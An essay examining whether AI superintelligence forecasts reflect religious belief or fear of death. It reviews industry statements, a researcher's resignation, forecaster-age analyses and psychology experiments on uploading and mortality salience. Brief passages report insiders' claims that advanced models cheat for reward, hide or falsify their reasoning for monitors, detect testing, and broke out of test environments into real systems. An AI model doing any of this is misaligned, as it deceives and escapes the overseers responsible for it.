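In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman suggests that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away. He expects AI to bring shared prosperity on a scale that seems unimaginable today, and eventually to make even the discovery of all of physics commonplace. His brief explanation is that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, worked and improved with more computing power and data. He admits that AI will disrupt jobs. A scholar of religion would find much to study in the essay, including its promise of a new age and Altman's role as a confident guide to it.

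Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* promises as much but argues for it differently. It imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would still be slowed by cell growth, clinical trials, missing data, and the resistance of people and laws to change. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, and estimates that it might achieve fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten. A biologist could dispute that estimate by questioning the assumed length of trials. The essay also warns against treating practical goals in religious terms.

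Religious terms still turned up in his company. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes a slide from several years earlier that came out in a lawsuit and summed up the future the company hoped to create as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Somebody there found the comparison natural, whether the slide's author meant it seriously or as a joke.

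According to Mills, some Anthropic staff think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once they are plainly better at keeping people alive. They compare this to giving up driving once cars can drive themselves more safely. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that it is "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, opposed handing authority to AI, arguing from Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to human beings and not to robots.

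Amodei has expressed fears as well as hopes about AI. In 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In a September 2026 essay, he called on companies and countries to pace the development of AI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei also warned in the essay that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

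### A resignation and its supporters

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, a few days before that essay appeared. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake, and said private companies should not make such a decision alone.

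Two colleagues who still work at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems, said the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

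Marks's observation has two possible explanations. People may become alarmed because of what they see at work, or alarmed people may look for that kind of work. The career advice that Ahmed and colleagues studied encourages alarmed people to do so, and Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Testimony from engineers who became worried only after they started the work would be more informative.

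Many people suspected that Coxon's warning was a publicity stunt. The science writer Philip Ball makes a related charge in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, saying that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's value, because he left after four months and his shares would have vested after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain if investors read his warning as praise. But he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to raise the value of those shares.

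In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the suspicion that fear of AI is marketing, saying that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. This answers critics who call the fear marketing, but not those who call it a faith, since believers are sincere and often believed long before there was money in it.

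In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that such fears were widespread inside the companies. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some believe the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back.

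Two dozen people willing to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of the staff, since alarm is a common reason for talking. They said that training by reward makes models better at cheating to get the reward, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people who monitor them. These claims are more useful than the number of people who made them, because they describe how models behave in tests that people who aren't alarmed could repeat.

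### What would count against a religious motive

Some critics still see all of this as religious. A month before Coxon resigned, the Washington Post article *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) compared the AI companies to feuding sects. It argues that an industry once concerned with means has turned to ultimate ends, and quotes a teenage Yudkowsky, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". The quotation is strong evidence about Yudkowsky at that age, but he has since come to oppose building superintelligence. Shullenberger's comparison can also account for this change, because religious revivals produce heretics as well as prophets.

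Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, describes the expected machines as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent. Few engineers would accept the description, and Amodei's essay is largely about what such machines could not do. A system could be dangerous without being omnipotent or conscious.

Rebecca Solnit responded to the resignation with *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), an essay whose title sets worshippers of machines against human beings. Most of its evidence concerns harm that AI is already doing. One example is a planned gas-fired power station in Texas, possibly the largest ever built in the United States, that would supply an Amazon data centre. Another is a false report, prepared with AI, that nearly led the American military into a clash with China. These problems would be just as serious if nobody in the industry worshipped machines.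 They also compete less with Coxon's fears than Solnit suggests. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising to introduce a bill to pause AI development, which should also please the climate campaigners on Solnit's side.

The historian Nils Gilman reads predictions of both abundance and extinction as religious. He writes that "the historical logic is the same" in both, because a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing the last judgement. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Eric Voegelin, who said that modern political movements tried to bring the end of history into the present. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, tells Gilman in the same piece that it seems silly to expect either heaven on earth or death for everyone, with "nothing in between".

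If hope and dread both count as signs of faith, an engineer who talks about superintelligence can avoid being called a believer only by predicting something moderate. Kelly expects slow and uneven improvement, so he counts as secular by this test. He is the only speaker who does, and also the only one with a religion, a Christian who dates his faith to an experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning. Moderate forecasts can also be badly wrong, as the expectation of a short war was in 1914.

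Gilman's version at least implies that the people involved enjoy their position as initiates. Coxon gave up that position when he left the industry altogether, and he said the decision should not rest with people like him. Hubinger said that his own employer had no plan, which does not fit the role of a prophet. A determined critic could call Coxon a martyr and Hubinger a penitent, but then no statement by anybody could count against the theory, and it would no longer explain why these men said what they did.

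A fairer test would track how beliefs change. Someone who believes out of religious need should keep the belief whatever the news, or reinterpret the news to fit, while someone persuaded by test results should be able to say beforehand which results would be reassuring, and should become less afraid if they arrive. Coxon gave some reasons of the second kind. He said that models can now detect when they are being tested, and he pointed to the summer's security incidents, in which, according to both companies, their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. If a year without such breakouts would make him worry less, that would count against a religious motive. Hubinger's figure would also be more useful to critics if he published what it was in 2021 and which results had changed it.

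## Do forecasters date the singularity to their own lifetimes?

If people believe in the singularity because they are afraid of dying, they should tend to expect it in time to save them. We can test this by comparing the dates they predict with their ages at the time.

### Uploaded at seventy

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until then. Maes collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and plotted each date against the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. She presented the results in a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, every forecaster's predicted date matched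 the year they would turn seventy.

Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the plot. Brooks described it in a book, and Kevin Kelly quoted his description in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007). Even if Brooks remembered it correctly, people who think uploading is two centuries away have little reason to announce a date, so any collection of public predictions will lean towards early ones. That could explain why the dates fell within the men's lifetimes, but not why they fell so close to the end of those lifetimes.

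Maes suggested that women might want immortality in silicon less than men do, because pregnancy and birth already give them a physical experience of making a copy of themselves. This is a milder version of the womb-envy theory. She could not test it with her plot, because the believers she knew were all men.

Kelly turned Maes's observation into a law and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope in predictions about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. The law reads, "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

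Kelly's law is a weaker claim than Maes's. A thirty-year-old who expects superhuman AI next year fits Kelly's law, but not a pattern in which rescue comes shortly before the forecaster would die. Kelly's evidence barely supports the weaker claim. He and a researcher gathered all the singularity predictions they could find, and half were for dates within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. That is less than the majority his law requires, even with a lifespan few people reach.

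Whether Kurzweil's forecast fits the pattern depends on the lifespan assumed for him. He turned seventy in 2018 and will be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity fits Kelly's law but misses Maes's benchmark by 27 years. A critic could use the lifespan Kurzweil himself expects, which is far longer than an actuary would predict, but it depends on the technology he is forecasting and so provides no fixed date for comparison. Vinge fits Maes's pattern better. In 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he died in 2024, a year after that period ended. However, he thought its arrival would end the human era, which fits poorly with the idea that he expected it to rescue him.

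Kelly also suggests that because change now seems so fast, people can hardly imagine the world after their own death, so they predict things they can picture happening within their lifetimes. If so, Maes's colleagues chose early dates because they struggled to imagine a later future, not because they feared death.

### Fifty-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of that date. They concluded that the evidence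 did not support the law.

That is enough to reject the pattern Brooks described, since 43 of the 55 predictions did not fit it. A weaker tendency might still exist, but to test for one we need to know how many predictions would fall near the forecaster's expected death by chance. Armstrong and Sotala do not give this figure, but we can estimate it from their graph, which covers thirty years on either side of the expected death. If predictions fell evenly across those sixty years, the middle ten would contain a sixth of them, or about nine of the 55. Armstrong and Sotala found twelve. Chance alone would produce twelve or more about one time in five, so the excess is only weak evidence of a tendency.

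This benchmark is rough because Armstrong and Sotala left predictions outside the sixty years off their graph. If the dates had spread evenly over fifty years on either side, chance would put only five or six in the middle, and twelve would look like a real excess. On the other hand, some forecasters appear more than once, so the 55 predictions are not independent. Even a real excess would not show that a wish to survive shaped the predictions. A sixty-year-old who can expect to live another twenty years, and who thinks for purely technical reasons that AI is twenty years away, would date its arrival to the year they can expect to die.

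A later analysis avoids the choice of benchmark. If forecasters want to be rescued in time, older ones should expect AI sooner, because they have less time to wait. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted delay, in a later version of the same dataset. A perfect match with the law would give a correlation close to -1, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in the delay. AI Impacts acknowledges that some other effect could be hiding a real relationship. Moravec and Minsky, for example, became more cautious as they grew older, and that kind of caution would lead older forecasters to predict longer delays.

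A more serious problem with using these data to test for a fear of death is that human-level AI, unlike uploading, would not itself save anyone from dying. The law might therefore hold for predictions of uploading, which Maes studied, and fail for predictions of human-level AI, which make up the later dataset. Her colleagues thought human-level AI would lead almost immediately to uploading, but many AI forecasters do not expect this. A fairer test would repeat her plot with new predictions of uploading and preserve the data, since hers were not kept.

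### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find that many forecasters chose dates a similar distance ahead. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. This explanation fits a researcher of fifty better than one of thirty, who will still be working when the date arrives. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which suggests that habit influenced the later ones too.

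Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Of the 62 supposed experts, 21 chose the 16-to-25-year range, as did 13 of the 33 supposed non-experts. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this division to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a prediction, and one of the options was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted everyone with that label as an expert and everyone without it as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups.

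Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation and counted those that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. They made up 54% of predictions by researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from amateurs. It doesn't affect the count of predictions near the forecaster's death, which didn't depend on how forecasters were classified.

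The new figures are consistent with wishful thinking, since people who had committed their careers to AGI gave some of the earliest dates. But people may also choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close, just as people alarmed by AI may look for jobs in AI safety.

### When the date is next year

Some forecasts are now so short that the lifespan test can no longer reveal much about the people who make them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that all the forecasters in their group, the AI Futures Project, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Nearly anyone can expect to live until 2027, including most eighty-year-olds, so such forecasts fit Kelly's law whatever the forecaster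 wants. They don't fit Maes's pattern, because a 35-year-old forecaster who hoped only to be rescued in time could have chosen a date forty or more years away.

These forecasters don't seem to be looking forward to the event. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Fear of dying may well be part of why they care, but they expect the machine to endanger them. A critic might instead suspect them of wanting to be important, but their ages and forecast dates can't show whether that is true.

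How forecasters change their dates is more informative. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved the middle of his forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reason given was that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling faster than he and his colleagues had thought. In August they published forecasts from their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up its own progress as much as they now believe it is. They changed their dates in November mainly because of a rough estimate of that speed-up by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

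In this account, the forecasters changed their minds because something happened that they had said in advance, with a number, would surprise them, not because they had grown older or fallen ill. Both changes brought the date closer, though. Moving it back just as readily after a year of slow progress would be stronger evidence of good reasoning.

### Hope or information

AI Impacts suggested another test for wishful thinking, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 allows a crude version. It covered AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

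The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. It also gives each group's median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The more hopeful groups expected the milestone sooner, as a theory of wishful thinking predicts.

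But three groups are a small sample, and the public also knows the least about AI, so differences in knowledge could produce nearly the same order. A better test would compare people within a group. If hopeful experts gave earlier dates than gloomy experts who had read the same research, hope would be the more likely explanation.

The panel's forecasts could also be used to repeat the lifespan test, because many members still give fairly distant dates for AGI. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone aged 46 in 2026 will turn 70 in 2050, so it would still be worth plotting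 individual forecasters' dates against their ages.

The panel's changes of mind look more like responses to news than like hope. Members had first rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in the summer of 2025, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters started below the experts and moved the most, as one would expect of people practised at correcting their forecasts.

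In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, 91% of those who responded thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Almost everyone in both groups can expect to be alive in 2030, so differences in life expectancy cannot explain the gap.

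Hope does not explain all of the difference either. In both groups, those who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, whereas people who were simply hopeful might expect great discoveries and play down the harm. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the researchers attribute the difference to people's experience of AI, and some of their figures support this. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

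Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. They disagreed about how fast it will improve, and on that question it is hard to separate the staff's experience from their interests. They see new models early, but they also chose to join the company, and many would profit if its models were that good. The survey methods also differed, because the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel and could answer "don't know", an option the 1,334 staff did not have. When the pollsters repeated the survey with other adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

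Wishful thinking should also lead forecasters to predict AI progress too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that most had predicted it too late. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Armstrong and Sotala had used famous unsolved problems as an example of where nobody can predict the date of a solution, because solving them takes new ideas as well as hard work.

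Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, and test scores and mathematics cover only part of the singularity. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment. Forecasters were generally cautious, with the heads of AI companies the main exception. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, and either hope or a sales pitch would produce an error in that direction.

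## Surveys and experiments on gender, religion and fear of death

Psychologists have asked students, library visitors and online volunteers how they feel about life extension, mind uploading and the singularity, and whether they are religious or afraid of death. This is a more direct way to learn what people want than comparing forecasters' ages with the dates they predict. In a few experiments, psychologists have also reminded people of death to see whether their answers change.

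The critics' theories make different predictions about who will find uploading most appealing. If it appeals to a male wish to escape the body, men should like it more than women. If it replaces a lost belief in heaven, as Farman's account implies, it should appeal most to people who expect no afterlife. If its appeal comes from fear of death, the people who fear death most should like it most, whatever their sex or religion.

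### Men, women and life extension

In *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (2019), Lifshin, Helm and colleagues surveyed 5,000 undergraduates in four studies. They asked about indefinite life extension, medical technology that would let people put off death as long as they liked. In every study, men supported it more than women did, and women believed more strongly in an afterlife.

That suggests women may be less interested in a longer life on earth because more of them expect an afterlife. The researchers tested this explanation and found that religiosity accounted for some of the gap between the sexes, and attitudes to science for some more. Lifshin told Dolan (2020), in *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women?*, that religion explains only a small portion of the gap, that attitudes to science seem to explain a larger one, and that most of it remains unexplained.

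Some feminist readings of uploading suggest that women's work caring for other people's bodies might explain the rest of the gap. But these students were about 19 on average, and few of them had probably raised a child or nursed a dying parent. Experience of caring is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, though girls may have learned by that age to expect the work. Lifshin says that surveys in Australia and Britain found the same gap among older people. With 5,000 respondents, even a tiny difference would be statistically reliable, so finding the gap repeatedly doesn't show that it is large.

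Fortune's *Will the human life span increase within your lifetime?* (2025) describes a consultancy's poll that asked what people expected rather than what they supported. More men than women thought the human lifespan would increase while they were alive. So men, as a group, both want longer lives more than women do and expect them more. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would listening to health and wellness podcasts, where people who sell supplements talk a good deal about longevity. Men in the poll were more likely than women to follow these podcasts.

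### Who approves of mind uploading

Michael Laakasuo's group in Helsinki studies uploading by asking people to judge a short story based on a description by Moravec. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. When they finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants use seven-point scales to answer questions such as whether he acted rightly and whether he should be punished.

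Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, gave versions of this story to 952 people in four studies. Among 268 Americans recruited online, men and women judged the scientist similarly. Among 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, men's and women's judgments differed by about half a point. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for religiosity but disappeared when they controlled for how much each person enjoyed science fiction.

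On that evidence, the apparent difference between men and women may reflect whether people grew up with stories about robots. A critic could object that the taste for science fiction is part of what needs explaining. People who already want to leave the body may seek out novels in which characters do so, and statistically adjusting for science fiction reading would then hide the effect of that desire.

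The Finnish study also varied where the scientist's mind went. Some participants read that he woke up in a computer, others in an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no detectable difference to their judgement. If the attraction of uploading were having no body, one might expect people to judge the computer differently from the chimpanzee. But about forty people read each version, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

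Laakasuo and colleagues also found that people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, and people who valued moral purity, condemned the scientist more. This is harder for the critics to explain, because if uploading expresses contempt for the flesh, one might expect it to appeal to people who find bodies disgusting. In the American sample, people who enjoyed careful reasoning condemned him less, but that effect vanished when the researchers controlled for how much people valued purity, so approval seems to depend more on not being squeamish than on being unusually rational.

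People who were more anxious about death were more accepting of the upload. So were people who condemned suicide, perhaps because they thought of the scientist as surviving. But older people condemned him more than younger people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the approach of death were a strong reason to favour uploading. Older people may have met the idea later in life, which again points to culture.

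A later study by the group, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), focused on the afterlife. Its 1,007 participants, all native English speakers, read the story and chose the statement closest to their view of what happens when we die. Approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 out of 7 among the 298 who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives in some form. Judging by the margins of error, the gap between the first and last groups is a little under half a standard deviation, which is moderate for such research.

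Farman's account predicts this order. The order doesn't refute Geraci's account, because people can keep the structure of a Christian hope after they stop believing in heaven, but continuing belief evidently doesn't make people keener on the technological version. The researchers also found that people who felt their existence mattered in the larger scheme of things approved of uploading less. That recalls O'Gieblyn, who took up Kurzweil's ideas when her life no longer seemed to be leading anywhere. However, the correlation was only −0.19, so this feeling accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval. The researchers had not specified these analyses in advance, and the results need to be confirmed in a new sample.

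All these figures measure moral approval of someone else's choice, and a respondent can think the scientist was within his rights without wanting to do the same. Laakasuo (2021) reported in *The dark path to eternal life* that approval is higher among people who score high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Such people may want eternal life more than others do, but it seems at least as likely that they are slower to condemn anyone, and that the approval ratings partly reflect this permissiveness.

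### Women worry more about AI

For *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans online, asking about the singularity by name. Women feared it more than men did, and men felt more positive about it. The effects were small, 0.27 for fear and 0.22 for positive feelings, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two groups' scores don't overlap. A woman picked at random from the sample would be more fearful than a randomly picked man about 63 times in 100.

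This is a single small sample, but a much larger survey supports the finding. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. In both groups, men were nearly twice as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Lack of knowledge about AI is unlikely to explain the gap among the experts, since the women in that group work on it.

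Women fear AI too, although most of the people who have turned that fear into a movement are men. In LessWrong's surveys in the 2010s, more than 80% of respondents were men. Men also far outnumbered women in the hopeful groups, such as Singler's student conference and Alcor.

Small average differences can produce lopsided groups at the extremes. If positive feelings about the singularity followed a bell curve in each sex, with the gap that Coelho and colleagues found, there would be about three men for every woman among the most enthusiastic 1% of the population. A male-dominated group of enthusiasts therefore doesn't imply that ordinary men and women differ very much. The same calculation for fear gives nearly four women for every man among the most fearful 1%. If LessWrong drew its members from those who fear AI most, most of them would be women. Something else must explain its male majority,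 such as an interest in programming or philosophy, or community habits that women found unwelcoming. These ratios are crude because they extrapolate from 151 men and women to the far ends of the curve, but the direction of the imbalance is clear.

The public and the movement also differ on religion. *God or the Machine?* (2026) describes two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, those with stronger religious commitments held more negative views of it. The researchers think social identity and moral unease about interfering with nature may help explain the link. They also examined whether people objected to "playing God" or believed that God had made humans in his image. Coelho and colleagues likewise found that more religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity,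 with a correlation of 0.21.

Devout people who worry that engineers are usurping God's role fear AI for a religious reason, and they would probably say so. Their fear is different from Hubinger's or Yudkowsky's, and different people hold it, since most members of LessWrong are not religious. The finding that religious people are alarmed by AI is therefore not evidence that the alarm of Hubinger, Yudkowsky and LessWrong is religious.

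Much of the fear of AI that surveys record has little to do with superintelligence. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, asked 10,000 people how they would feel about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, journalists and religious workers. People were more afraid when they thought a job needed qualities that AI could not supply, such as warmth or fairness. Dong and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 11% of East Asians. That gap fits Geraci's contrast between America and Japan, but differences in government policy and newspaper coverage could explain it just as well.

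### Experiments with reminders of death

A survey can show that people who fear death approve of uploading, but not that the fear causes the approval. To test that, researchers have to change the fear and measure whether approval changes. Their usual method comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people cannot bear to dwell on the knowledge that they will die, so they protect themselves by believing that they will survive in some form. The survival may be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as through a nation, a family or a body of work.

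To test the theory, experimenters use a procedure called mortality salience. They ask half the participants to describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, and what they think will happen to them as they die. The other half answer the same questions about something unpleasant but not fatal, often dental pain. After a delay filled with another task, the experimenters measure attitudes. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death should hold more firmly to their view of the world, a response psychologists call worldview defence. They might, for example, prefer an essay that praises their country to one that criticises it.

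In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018), Lifshin's group tested how a reminder of death, or an essay presenting life extension as plausible, affected people's belief in an afterlife and their support for the technology. Among less religious participants, either one lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. Their statistical analysis suggested that support rose because belief had fallen. But both were responses to the same treatment, so the order is uncertain, and people who came to support life extension might equally have felt less need to believe in an afterlife.

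Either way, this is the most direct experimental support for the idea that fear of death makes secular people look to technology. The participants were not enthusiasts beforehand, and a reminder of death was enough to shift their views towards technology.

Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, asked whether the prospect of a longer life could also calm people. They studied atheists, first reanalysing older data, which proved ambiguous. In their first experiment, 382 atheists received material that either confirmed or denied an afterlife, thought about death or a control topic, and then had a chance to defend their secular outlook. The second experiment, with 360 atheists, followed the same steps, but the opening material supported either an afterlife or indefinite life extension through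 medicine.

When Vail and colleagues primed atheists with the afterlife, thinking about death made them defend their outlook more strongly. It had no such effect on atheists who had read about medical life extension instead. The researchers conclude that natural but not supernatural immortality can protect atheists against the thought of death. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* describes the result as a reduction in atheists' fear of death, but Vail and colleagues measured how strongly they defended their outlook, not how frightened they were.

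The result may also have another explanation. An article about medical progress reflects well on science, and atheists may feel less need to defend their outlook after reading something that affirms it. The experimenters could separate the two explanations by adding a third article about a scientific achievement that doesn't save lives.

In *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) report a 2013 experiment on 110 American students, 76 women and 34 men. Every student wrote about death, then filled in two personality questionnaires, which served as a delay. They next read one of three randomly assigned articles, on life extension, consciousness after death or teleportation. After reading another passage on a neutral subject, they completed twenty word fragments. Six of these could become either an ordinary word or a death-related one. COFF_ _,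 for instance, could become "coffee" or "coffin". The researchers took a higher number of death-related words as a sign that death was more on the student's mind.

The average number of death-related words, out of a possible six, was as follows.

| Article | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Afterlife | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Men who read about life extension produced fewer death-related words than men who read about the afterlife, a statistically significant difference. Among women, the articles made no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, life extension reduced men's thoughts of death compared with the control condition, but this holds only if the control is the afterlife article. Compared with the neutral article, which was about teleportation, the reduction among men was not statistically significant (p = .206).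 Reading about life extension may have reduced men's thoughts of death, or reading about the afterlife may have increased them.

The researchers had also expected life extension to work best on the less religious, but it did not. The theory that technology stands in for heaven depends more on this prediction than on the difference between the sexes. The 34 men were divided among three articles, so each average for men is based on about eleven people.

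### The replication record

These experiments depend on mortality salience, a method that has fared poorly over the past decade. Its best-known test is *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), in which 21 American laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. People wrote about their own death or a control topic, then compared the writer of a pro-American essay with the writer of an anti-American one. About half the laboratories designed the study themselves from the published description, while the others followed detailed advice from the original researchers and other experts.

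The organisers wanted to test whether expert advice helps, but they couldn't because neither set of laboratories found the effect. The average effect across all the laboratories was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The organisers collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run a study about patriotism at such a time. That is a reasonable worry about this experiment, but other studies have also failed to find the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* covers 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans, and *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports several more failures.

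A larger project, reported in *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), had more success with a narrower question. It tested whether writing about death makes people think of death, and did not test worldview defence. The researchers published their plan before collecting data from 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants wrote about death or dental pain, some then read a news article about a renovated hotel, and all did a word task. When the task was to complete word fragments, people who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. When the task was to make words from a set of letters, the difference was 0.06.

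People who have just written about death are slightly quicker to think of related things, such as coffins, so the reminder works in that sense. But the effect was stronger immediately than after the delay, which is a problem for the theory. Its supporters had assumed that people first push thoughts of death out of mind and that the thoughts later return, which would explain why defensive attitudes appear only after a pause. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* calls that assumption post hoc and says the new results contradict it.

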